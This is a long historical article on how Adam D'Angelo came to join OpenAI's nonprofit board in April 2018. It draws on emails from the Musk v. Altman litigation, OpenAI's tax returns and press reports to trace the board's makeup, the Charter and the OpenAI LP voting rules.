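# Adam D'Angelo's appointment to the OpenAI nonprofit board in 2018

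## How a board seat came open and D'Angelo was considered for it

Adam D'Angelo is an American internet entrepreneur best known for co-founding the question-and-answer site Quora. In April 2018 he joined the board of OpenAI, which was then a small research charity in San Francisco and now develops ChatGPT. He replaced Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor whose departure OpenAI had announced two months earlier. D'Angelo has been on the board since. In November 2023 he was one of four directors who voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was the only one of the six directors to keep his seat when Altman returned.

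Most of what the public knows about D'Angelo's selection comes from private emails that surfaced through a lawsuit, Musk v. Altman. Musk accused Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of using a charity to enrich themselves. In May 2026 an Oakland jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, puts the emails in order, and its editor reports checking each one for accuracy. Three emails from early 2018 name D'Angelo. He wrote none of them, and together they contain fewer than thirty words about him.

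### OpenAI and its board

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI with several others in December 2015. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that its mission has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all humanity. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had nothing close to AGI at the time. Its showpiece was a program that had beaten the best human players at one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2.

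A charity has no shareholders, so its board of directors is its highest authority. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and they usually choose new directors too. Altman's plan for OpenAI followed this pattern. In a November 2015 email, he told Musk that the two of them and Sutskever would form the first board, which would then elect two outsiders by majority vote. He also wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The bylaws OpenAI adopted may have differed, but the plan suggests that the founders expected directors to vote on who ran the laboratory and whether it released dangerous technology.

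By the start of 2018 the board had five members: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropic funder.

D'Angelo was 33 and had spent his career at consumer internet companies. At school he had worked with Mark Zuckerberg and others on a program that suggested music, and in 2002 he won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. He earned a degree in computer science at the California Institute of Technology and became Facebook's first chief technology officer. He left Facebook in 2008 and founded Quora the next year with Charlie Cheever, another former Facebook engineer. In 2012 he put $20 million of his own money into Quora. He was also an early adviser to Instagram and an early investor in Asana, a maker of work-management software.

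### The quarrel over control

Musk's seat came open after a long argument about money. In a timeline published during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) traces the argument to early 2017, when its founders realised that the computing power for AGI would cost billions of dollars. That summer, Musk and the others agreed that the next step was a for-profit company, then spent six weeks negotiating over who would control it.

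Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In an email of 13 September 2017, he proposed to appoint four directors, with three other seats for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve or even sixteen people. He wanted each director to understand technology deeply, know at least the basics of AI and have "strong & sensible morals". D'Angelo would easily have met the first requirement. The emails don't show whether he met the other two.

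Brockman and Sutskever objected a week later. They wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and told Altman in the same message that they could not fully trust his judgement either. Musk replied nine minutes later that they could leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay.

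OpenAI was a defendant when it published its timeline, and the summary favours its case. The emails support its central point, since Musk asked in writing for initial control. Musk's position at the trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, was that he had supported a for-profit entity and objected only when it overshadowed the charity. The two accounts are closer than the lawyers made them sound, because Musk could have favoured a company in 2017 and also wanted to run it.

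OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being, which left it short of money. One idea for raising more was an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. In January 2018 Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the offering.

### Six names

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a chart of the institutions submitting papers to a leading machine-learning conference, which showed Google far ahead. Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's other founders within the hour and told them they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He rejected the coin offering. He saw only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, perhaps both at once. Expanding OpenAI, he wrote, would take far larger donations and "highly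 credible people joining our board". He called the current board situation "very weak" and said his own involvement would drop to near zero if nothing changed.

In its timeline, OpenAI summarizes Musk's email as saying that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. The email is less definite, because the first of his two options included a stronger board. Musk hardened his position early the next morning. He forwarded Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow" and called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google.

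Brockman had already replied, late on the evening of 31 January. Under the heading "Fundraising", he reported that he and Sutskever were able to convince reputable people that AGI could arrive within ten years. Some of those people were ready to donate, and they were even more interested in investing. He then listed his top six suggestions for the board, all from "the people we've been talking to".

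OpenAI blacked out the six names when it published this email in December 2024. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'* prints them from a copy that came out later in the litigation:

- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn
- Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve
- Adam D'Angelo
- Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur
- Herb Allen, an investment banker
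- Terah Lyons, head of the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* provides a small check on this list. Its redacted text still shows Brockman's remark that the sixth person "heads Partnership on AI" and that she would bring "a lot of outside credibility". That fits Lyons, who is also sixth on the unredacted list. No comparable remark about D'Angelo has come to light, so Brockman's particular reason for suggesting him is unknown. The general reason, judging from the context, is that OpenAI needed both money and respectable names, and D'Angelo was one of the people it was courting.

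"Reid, Gabe and Adam are two thumbs up from me," Musk wrote on 1 February, adding that he did not yet know the other three well enough. D'Angelo therefore had the approval of the man he would replace. But Musk was still a director at the time. He and his correspondent were discussing how to enlarge a weak board with Musk on it, and neither described D'Angelo as a successor.

Later in his email, Brockman urged OpenAI to put more effort into "the safety/control problem", meaning the difficulty of keeping a very capable AI system under human control. He treated this as a matter of research and reputation and did not connect it to the candidates. He did not mention whether anyone had asked the six for their views on it.

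### Musk's departure

On 20 February 2018, partway through a post about new donors, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. It said that as Tesla became more focused on AI, his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict".

That reason was true but incomplete. On the same day, Musk held a farewell meeting with the staff and told them, by OpenAI's account, that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he believed only Tesla could raise enough money. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who attended, testified in 2026 that Musk seemed to want to race towards AGI and would be hiring from the same pool of engineers. Achiam told him that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass, KTVU reported. The conflict of interest was therefore real, and more immediate than "potential future" suggests. The post left out the failed negotiation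 over control and Musk's judgment, three weeks earlier, that OpenAI was heading for certain failure.

Musk's departure also left a gap in the budget. He had pledged $1 billion, according to OpenAI's court filing, but gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), are less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony that losing Musk raised questions about whether OpenAI could still get funding. Altman also testified that the departure lifted the morale of employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB.

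The February post names as donors three of the six people Brockman suggested. McCaleb and Newell were new donors, and Hoffman was "significantly increasing" what he gave. An email from April, quoted by PC Gamer, puts Newell's donation at $20,008,279. D'Angelo is not on the list, though he may have given later or privately. His absence makes it harder to argue that he got his seat by donating, since the six candidates included larger and better-documented donors.

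At the end of the post, OpenAI said that Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman remained on the board. It promised to "add another director soon" and to expand the board further over time. Four directors can split evenly, which is a practical reason to add a fifth, although nobody in the emails mentions it.

### The "potential fifth"

D'Angelo's name comes up again on 25 March 2018, in a message to Musk from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. She first reported that Altman had dropped the coin offering and was working on an arrangement that would let large companies invest for a return capped at fifty times their money. She then turned to the board.

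Musk had not formally resigned. Zilis wrote that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation effective 20 February. OpenAI had therefore been describing a board of four for almost five weeks while Musk was still formally a fifth director. The point is legally minor, but it means OpenAI was lining up a replacement for Musk before he had formally given up the seat.

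Zilis was also a possible director. Altman was willing to have her join and step down if a conflict of interest arose later, but he worried that others would see her departure as a sign of a lasting falling-out. She told Musk that she should stay off the board for now and remain "an ambiguous advisor". In the next sentence she wrote that OpenAI had D'Angelo "as the potential fifth to take your place, which seems great?" The sequence suggests that her hesitation and his candidacy were connected, but they were not necessarily competing for one seat, since OpenAI had already announced plans to add more directors.

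This is the best evidence that OpenAI chose D'Angelo specifically to replace Musk, but it is second-hand. Zilis was passing on what she had learned of OpenAI's plans. Her word "potential" suggests that nothing was final, and her "they" could mean Altman alone, Altman and Brockman, or all four remaining directors. It is therefore still unknown who first approached D'Angelo, or whether OpenAI first tried Hoffman or Newell, the other two men Musk had approved. Hoffman joined the board later and Newell became an informal adviser, so D'Angelo may have been the first of the three to be available. This is a guess, because the emails from these months contain no invitation to him, no refusal from anyone else and no record of a vote. In 2026 Altman and Achiam testified about this period, but their testimony, as reported by KTVU and Bloomberg Government, concerned Musk's exit and its consequences and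 does not answer these questions.

Musk kept a courtesy role in OpenAI's affairs through the spring. On 2 April Altman sent him a draft of the Charter and asked for his thoughts, and Musk replied within the hour that it "sounds fine". On 23 April Zilis wrote to him again, now treating his departure from the board as complete. Altman and Brockman had asked her to join an informal advisory board whose only member so far was Newell. She thought that would suit her better than the formal board, given her potential conflicts.

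## The April 2018 announcement and what D'Angelo said

D'Angelo joined the board on 24 April 2018, the day after Zilis wrote to Musk about the advisory board. The date comes from John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Loeber wrote it five and a half years later, the day after Altman was dismissed, when people on Twitter were asking who OpenAI's directors were. He worked out the answer from archived web pages and OpenAI's tax returns.

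Loeber is probably right about the day. He says that he found no announcement for two other 2018 directors, Reid Hoffman and Sue Yoon, and relied on their LinkedIn profiles, so he gives only a month for each. He gives an exact day for D'Angelo with no such caveat, which suggests that he had seen a dated notice. No copy of that notice has turned up, so it is unclear whether OpenAI published a blog post, a tweet or both.

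The other evidence is consistent with Loeber's date but much less precise. Zilis was still calling D'Angelo the "potential" fifth director on 25 March, and OpenAI listed him as a director in its Form 990, a charity's yearly tax return, for 2018, which leaves a window of nine months. The directors may also have voted before 24 April, with OpenAI announcing the appointment that day. OpenAI did not always announce board changes when they formally happened, and had announced Musk's departure more than a month before he formally resigned.

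Loeber describes D'Angelo as the chief executive of Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and links his arrival to OpenAI's promise in February to add another director soon. Loeber gives no other reason for the choice. His description may repeat OpenAI's own, but nearly everyone introduced D'Angelo by those two jobs, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI wrote.

### Little notice in the press

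No press report of the appointment from 2018 has turned up either. By contrast, Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, covered Musk's exit for Fortune the next day, and The Verge also ran a story. ITPro's *Elon Musk steps down from OpenAI board to dodge “potential future conflict”* remarked that OpenAI had reduced a fairly major change to "a small footnote" in a post about donors. OpenAI was that quiet about losing its most famous director, so it would not be surprising if it also made little of his replacement.

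The Charter also got some attention that April. *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018), an online chronology, links to discussions of the Charter on LessWrong, Reddit and Hacker News, and to an article in The Next Web whose headline identified OpenAI as the company Musk had co-founded. An editor revised the chronology's entry on the Charter on 4 May, ten days after D'Angelo joined, without adding anything about him. So reporters and hobbyists were following OpenAI, but mostly because of Musk and its plans to build AGI.

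D'Angelo's new role went unmentioned even where it was relevant. On 6 June he spoke to more than 200 students and staff at Waseda University in Tokyo about internet business and the future of AI. The university's write-up, *Founder and CEO of Quora speaks on internet entrepreneurship and AI* (2018), mentions his jobs at Quora and Facebook but not OpenAI, whose board he had joined six weeks earlier. The organisers may have used an old biography. Wider interest in his seat came only with Altman's dismissal in November 2023, when news outlets published guides to the directors. One of them, Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*, gives only the year he joined, 2018.

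### The Charter he joined under

In the February post about donors, OpenAI had also promised a statement of its principles. It published that statement, the Charter, on 9 April, fifteen days before D'Angelo joined the board.

The Charter defines AGI by what a system can do, so a machine could meet the definition without being conscious or thinking like a person. But it would have to work largely on its own and beat humans at most economically valuable work, so a program that wins at a video game falls far short. The definition is also loose, because OpenAI did not specify a test, how to count "most" work, or who would decide that a system had qualified.

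Under the first of the four principles that follow, broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI for the good of everyone, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Humanity as a whole has no way to take part in board meetings or replace the board, so the directors would have to work out for themselves what the duty required.

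Altman had proposed something similar to Musk in June 2015, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, a group of five would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The less famous board that D'Angelo joined had much the same job under the Charter.

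In the Charter's second principle, long-term safety, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for adequate precautions. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

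This was a striking promise, given why OpenAI's founders had started it. In his first email to Musk about the idea, in May 2015, Altman wrote that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Under the Charter, OpenAI might one day have had to help DeepMind. That would depend on whether DeepMind counted as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and on how close it really was. OpenAI named nobody to judge this. A charity's directors have the final say, so D'Angelo might one day have had to vote on whether OpenAI should stop competing.

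Under the third principle, technical leadership, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the frontier of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy on safety and policy would not be enough. A director could cite this principle to argue for going faster and the second to argue for holding back. The Charter has no rule for choosing between them until a rival is close to AGI.

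The fourth, cooperative orientation, covers work with other institutions and the sharing of research. OpenAI warned that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. The founders had already discussed this in January 2016, when Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

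### D'Angelo's own words

Around the time he joined the board, D'Angelo reportedly said that work on general AI, done with safety in mind, was important and underappreciated. No copy of the original statement has turned up, so its exact wording and occasion are uncertain, and it would be unwise to infer much from a single phrase.

If the report is accurate, D'Angelo was endorsing OpenAI's goal as well as its caution. Calling work on "general AI", or AGI, underappreciated means that it deserved more money, talent or attention than it was getting. Brockman made a similar pitch to potential donors and directors that winter, and D'Angelo may have heard it from him directly. Whether D'Angelo accepted Brockman's ten-year forecast is unknown.

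The part about safety is harder to interpret, because keeping safety in mind could mean anything from ordinary careful engineering to a willingness to halt a project. It could also simply describe OpenAI, which Fortune and The Verge had both called an "AI safety group" in headlines that February. The remark fits the Charter's principle of technical leadership well, but its principle of long-term safety only in a general way. In the remark, D'Angelo didn't say how dangerous AGI might be, how fast OpenAI should move, or when a board should overrule the people running the laboratory, and he didn't mention the promise to stop competing.

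The Waseda talk is better evidence because the university published D'Angelo's words within a month. Asked about the future of AI, he said he was "relatively optimistic". He acknowledged that "it will become important to manage the risks associated with AI", but believed that "things will generally get better". He also hoped that humans and AI would work together.

D'Angelo's answer suggests that he took the risks seriously and expected people to cope with them. His use of the future tense may matter, because he spoke of risks that would become important to manage, whereas OpenAI's Charter already committed it to safety research. But he was talking to students at an event about entrepreneurship, and Waseda University printed only a few sentences of his answer. The risks he had in mind could have been lost jobs or misuse rather than loss of control over a very capable system. His answer is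 therefore weak evidence of how he would vote on a safety question.

He said more at Waseda about how he chose his work. He had joined Facebook while still a student, against advice that a larger company would look better on his résumé, because he liked social networking and wanted to have a lot of impact. He left because Facebook would succeed without him, whereas Quora would not exist unless he started it. Similar reasoning may have drawn him to OpenAI, a small laboratory doing work he considered underappreciated, but this is a guess, since he did not apply the reasoning to OpenAI himself.

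D'Angelo may also have set out his views on AI at greater length before 2018. He answered many questions on Quora while building up the site, so his answers there are the obvious place to look.

### How OpenAI introduced later directors

D'Angelo's appointment was fairly well publicised by OpenAI's standards in 2018, which were quite different three years later. Loeber found no official announcement for Hoffman or Yoon, and nothing on when or how the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley joined the board, though she was a director by the end of 2018.

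In May 2021 OpenAI (2021) gave Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, a full announcement of his own. OpenAI first explained that it had chosen him because it needed "expertise in public policy as well as technology", then listed his qualifications, including his three terms in the House of Representatives and his part in writing bipartisan legislation on a national AI strategy. Altman praised his "rare combination of expertise", and Brockman called him one of the leading experts in AI public policy.

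That September, OpenAI (2021) did the same for Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. The announcement credited her with deep expertise in AI policy and summarised a paper in which she and her co-authors called for new ways to test AI models and for sharing information about accidents. Brockman said he valued her thinking about "the long-term risks and effects of AI", and Altman mentioned her emphasis on safety.

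These announcements made clear what each new director was supposed to contribute. The surviving record of D'Angelo's appointment gives only two job titles and a promise to fill a seat. OpenAI's growth probably explains part of the difference, since by 2021 it had more reason to care how its board looked to outsiders. The directors' backgrounds may also explain part of it. Hurd and Toner had public records on AI policy that OpenAI could cite, while D'Angelo's reputation came from building websites.

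The directors who joined in 2021 were no more specific than the remark attributed to D'Angelo. Hurd said he was excited to join a "thoughtful, values-driven company", and Toner said she strongly believed in "building AI for the benefit of all". Neither said how large the dangers were or when a board should step in. New directors rarely do, so it would be unfair to read D'Angelo's silence on these points as a lack of interest.

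OpenAI said much more when it announced a more recent appointment. Paul Christiano, who joined the board in September 2026, is a leading researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, described alignment as "a difficult technical problem". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said Christiano would strengthen its oversight and the work of its Safety and Security Committee.

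## The other directors in 2018 and 2019 and where D'Angelo fitted

The four directors D'Angelo joined in April 2018 all had closer ties to OpenAI than he did. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had co-founded it and held its top jobs. Karnofsky had joined the board in 2017 as part of a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the funder he led.

Of the three founders on the board, Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever, the research director, each worked 40 hours a week in 2018, according to the tax data in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. OpenAI reported ten hours a week for Altman, its president, and paid him nothing. He was still running Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups. Sutskever was the only director who had made his career in machine-learning research.

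This board differed slightly from the one Altman had planned in 2015. He had wanted Sutskever on it from the start, but the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list only Musk, Altman and the chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as directors for 2016. Clark was still a director at some point in 2017 but had left the board by February 2018.

### Karnofsky's seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) agreed to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. One year's payment equaled about 30% of the contributions OpenAI reported for 2017. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership. It said the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy.

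Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment, close analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely. It no longer saw any clear disagreement, but would not be surprised if new ones arose. No comparable assignment for D'Angelo is known.

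OpenAI did not employ Karnofsky, but he had personal ties to its staff. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers also advised Open Philanthropy.

It is hard to tell how much Karnofsky achieved. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter recalls that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also warns that influence on a board is difficult to prove. The recollection is informal, but it fits the role Open Philanthropy had described.

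### Four more directors

D'Angelo was therefore probably the second outsider on a board of five. Four more people joined over the next two years or so, although the sources give different dates.

| Director | Background | Tie to OpenAI | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Start-up investor | Co-founder and president, later chief executive | 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | Software engineer | Co-founder and chief technology officer | By 2017 |
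| Ilya Sutskever | Machine-learning researcher | Co-founder and research director | By 2017 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Philanthropic funder | Led the funder that gave $30 million | 2017 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, formerly at Facebook | None known before he joined | April 2018 |
| Sue Yoon | Venture capital, later robotics at Google | None known before she joined | 2018, probably September |
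| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None known before she joined | 2018, month unknown |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn, venture capitalist | Donor | March 2018 or up to a year later |
| Shivon Zilis | AI investor, then worked for Musk's companies | Unpaid adviser from 2016 | Probably 2020 |

The best evidence is OpenAI's Form 990s. A charity must name everyone who served as a director at any time in the year, and an officer signs the form under penalty of perjury. Clark, who was also OpenAI's secretary, signed the 2018 return on 15 November 2019. Under OpenAI's procedure, he was to get the board finance committee's approval first. A return can still contain mistakes, but it deserves more trust than a LinkedIn profile. Its main limitation is that it usually gives only the year in which someone served.

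ProPublica has OpenAI's lists of directors for each year. For 2018 OpenAI named Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, Yoon, McCauley and Musk, noting that Musk had resigned on 21 February. The 2019 list adds Hoffman and omits Musk, and the 2020 list adds Zilis and omits Yoon. D'Angelo is on every list from 2018 onwards.

Hoffman's starting date is the least certain. Loeber took March 2018 from Hoffman's LinkedIn profile. But on 25 March Zilis still called D'Angelo the potential fifth director, and he would have been the sixth if Hoffman had already joined. Hoffman could have joined in the last week of March, or Zilis's information could have been out of date. Hoffman's absence from the 2018 return is harder to explain, because he was a director by the time Clark signed it.

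One detail in the return supports the earlier date. OpenAI reported eight voting members at the end of 2018 but named only seven people who were still serving, so Hoffman could be the eighth. But whoever filled in the form may have counted all eight names on the list, including Musk's. OpenAI also reported six independent members, but this doesn't show which of the two was counted. The form's test of independence depends largely on pay, so Altman could have passed it, and the total comes to six with either Musk or Hoffman. A starting date of March 2019 would fit all the returns and the email, so the year on Hoffman's profile may be wrong, though that is speculation.

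OpenAI seems to have listed Zilis as a director before she became one. In a post dated 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) named five directors who were not employees: D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Hoffman, Zilis and McCauley. But its return for 2019, which should have included anyone who served for even a day, omits Zilis. The return does include Yoon, which would be consistent with the post if she had served until early March. However, Loeber found that OpenAI's new homepage, published on the same day as the post, listed Yoon as a director and not Zilis. Yoon's LinkedIn profile gives November 2019 as her departure date, and OpenAI's website still listed her then.

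In May 2026, Zilis testified about her time on the board at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Local News Matters reported that she joined in 2020, after Altman invited her, and served until 2023. *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives the same years. This agrees with the tax returns, so 2020 is much more likely to be correct.

Loeber wondered whether the March 2019 post was a mistake. Alternatively, OpenAI may have edited the list after Zilis replaced Yoon and kept the original date. In a footnote, OpenAI describes the list as the board on 11 March 2019, but it could have added the footnote later. An archived copy from that month would show whether the list was changed. If it was, the post is also weaker evidence that Hoffman was a director by March, although the 2019 return confirms that he served at some point that year.

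D'Angelo's appointment left the three founders with a three-to-two majority over the outsiders if Hoffman joined later, or an even split if Hoffman was already on the board. Either way, the outsiders had a majority by the end of 2018, after Yoon and McCauley joined.

### OpenAI LP and the voting rule

In March 2019, eleven months after D'Angelo joined the board, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could raise money from investors and offer employees something like start-up equity. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, so D'Angelo and the other directors were now overseeing a business as well as a charity. Most employees moved to the company, and the nonprofit's own spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

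OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, twice the figure Zilis had mentioned to Musk a year earlier. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees also had to sign agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

The company was a limited partnership, which is run by a general partner, while its limited partners have a financial interest but little say. OpenAI said in its 2020 return, according to Civic Intelligence, that the nonprofit kept control of the company through the general partner. The nonprofit also required the partnership agreement to put the charity's purposes ahead of maximising profits for the other partners.

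OpenAI adopted two rules to protect the board from the investors' interests. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, including any decision on payouts to investors and employees. On a board of eight, no more than three directors could therefore hold stakes, and at least five could vote on such decisions.

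OpenAI did not explain in the post who would decide whether a conflict existed under the rules, apart from payouts, which always counted. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and OpenAI did not specify whether a foundation's investment counted as its founder's stake. Hoffman would not necessarily profit personally from the investment, but he might still want it to do well. The rules also covered only stakes in OpenAI LP, so they did not deal with a director whose own company competed with OpenAI. This problem arose for D'Angelo when Quora launched Poe.

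### Did D'Angelo hold a stake?

There is no sign that D'Angelo held a stake in OpenAI LP in 2019, but the evidence does not rule it out. When OpenAI announced the rules, it did not say which directors held stakes. If all three founders had held them, the quota on a board of eight would have been full and D'Angelo could not have had one, but it is not clear that all three did.

OpenAI and its related companies paid D'Angelo nothing from 2018 to 2023, according to tax return data from ProPublica. His first reported pay was $140,000 from a related organisation in 2024. But OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 shows that Zilis, another outside director, received $200,000 that year for ten hours a week.

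In the same return, OpenAI reported that four of its eight directors were independent. They were almost certainly D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky and McCauley, since the other four received pay from the nonprofit or its related companies. But a director can meet the tax form's test for independence and still own part of a partnership, so the return does not rule out a stake. OpenAI had a written policy requiring directors to disclose possible conflicts every year. Those disclosures would be better evidence than the returns, but they are not public.

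### How D'Angelo compared

D'Angelo was an outside technology executive with engineering experience, so he could probably follow arguments about computing power or software better than most outside directors. But he was not an AI researcher, and he did not work professionally on AI safety or policy.

Karnofsky was the closest the board had to an outside safety specialist. He ran a funder that treated advanced AI as a serious risk, and he had a formal role overseeing OpenAI's work on that risk. His expertise was in choosing what to fund, and he had technical advisers. D'Angelo had the stronger engineering background, but he would probably have had to rely on Karnofsky or OpenAI's staff when a decision depended on alignment research.

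Hoffman resembled D'Angelo more closely, since both had founded large consumer internet companies. By 2018 Hoffman was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, and he had been donating to OpenAI before he joined its board. D'Angelo had no known financial tie of that kind, so he was the more independent of the two if independence means more than not being an employee.

McCauley is harder to classify because so little is known about her appointment. She was a technology entrepreneur, like D'Angelo. By November 2023 she also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, alongside Helen Toner. Loeber argues that this made their votes too predictable, but one of his readers disputes his description of the group as highly ideological. Loeber does not say when McCauley joined the advisory board, so this evidence does not show that she was an AI policy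 specialist in 2018.

D'Angelo was therefore not the only outside technologist on the board, especially after Yoon joined. He may not have spent much time on board work. OpenAI listed him at three hours a week in 2018, but it listed the same figure for Karnofsky, Yoon, McCauley and even Musk, who left in February, so the figure looks like a standard entry rather than a record of actual hours.

D'Angelo also had long-standing links to Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded Karnofsky's grant. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook in 2004 and left in 2008, the same year as D'Angelo. He then co-founded Asana, in which D'Angelo was an early investor. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded Open Philanthropy through their foundation, Good Ventures, which lists the OpenAI grant on its website. Open Philanthropy announced the grant in March 2017, thirteen months before D'Angelo joined the board. There is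 no known evidence that Moskovitz had any part in D'Angelo's selection.

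## What D'Angelo said and did as a director after 2019

D'Angelo's next known statements about AGI after his 2018 remarks date from 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Quora was offering it alongside rival chatbots through a service called Poe.

### His posts and signature in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. D'Angelo signed it, as did Altman, Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, but Brockman did not.

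D'Angelo's posts on X that summer were more excited. On 20 August he wrote that it was "so incredible" to be living through the creation of AGI, which would "probably be the most important event in the history of the world". Five days later he predicted that "we (or our artificial descendants)" would divide history into the time before AGI and the time after it. On 17 September he recommended *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, as "a pretty good articulation of the unintended consequences" of trying to pause AI research to reduce risk. Belrose argued, among other things, that safety researchers need capable models to experiment on, and that a pause would let countries that ignored it take the lead.

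These posts are quoted from copies that people shared online in November 2023, while trying to work out what the directors who had dismissed Altman thought about AI. They disagreed about D'Angelo. One person was surprised to find him on OpenAI's board and thought, from the posts, that he was not much concerned about AI risk, but said this was only an impression. Another listed a connection to AI safety for each of the four directors, and cited D'Angelo's signature as his.

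The first reading depends heavily on tone. In the two August posts, D'Angelo described how much AGI would matter but didn't say whether it would go well. Someone who expected a catastrophe could also call it the most important event in history, although probably not with such enthusiasm. The phrase "artificial descendants" sounds relaxed about a prospect that alarms many safety researchers, but it is a passing remark. His praise for Belrose's essay is better evidence because it concerns a policy, but even there he objected to a method of reducing risk without dismissing the risk itself.

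The signature is stronger evidence than the posts because the statement explicitly mentions extinction. But signing it didn't commit D'Angelo to any estimate of the danger or any particular policy. Altman signed it too, so the signature can't explain why D'Angelo voted to dismiss him.

The two readings are compatible, since D'Angelo could have believed both that the risk of extinction deserved a global effort and that pausing research was a bad way to reduce it. That would fit the cautious optimism he expressed at Waseda in 2018. He went further by signing the statement, which publicly expressed concern about extinction.

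### Poe and the conflict of interest

D'Angelo also posted about AI on 25 October 2023, three weeks before Altman's dismissal, this time apparently to promote Poe. He was excited about helping smaller AI research groups and companies that could not afford to build and market their own apps reach a large audience. He wrote that the revenue would help them train bigger models. An OpenAI director was therefore promoting a service that could bring customers to OpenAI's competitors and help pay for their research.

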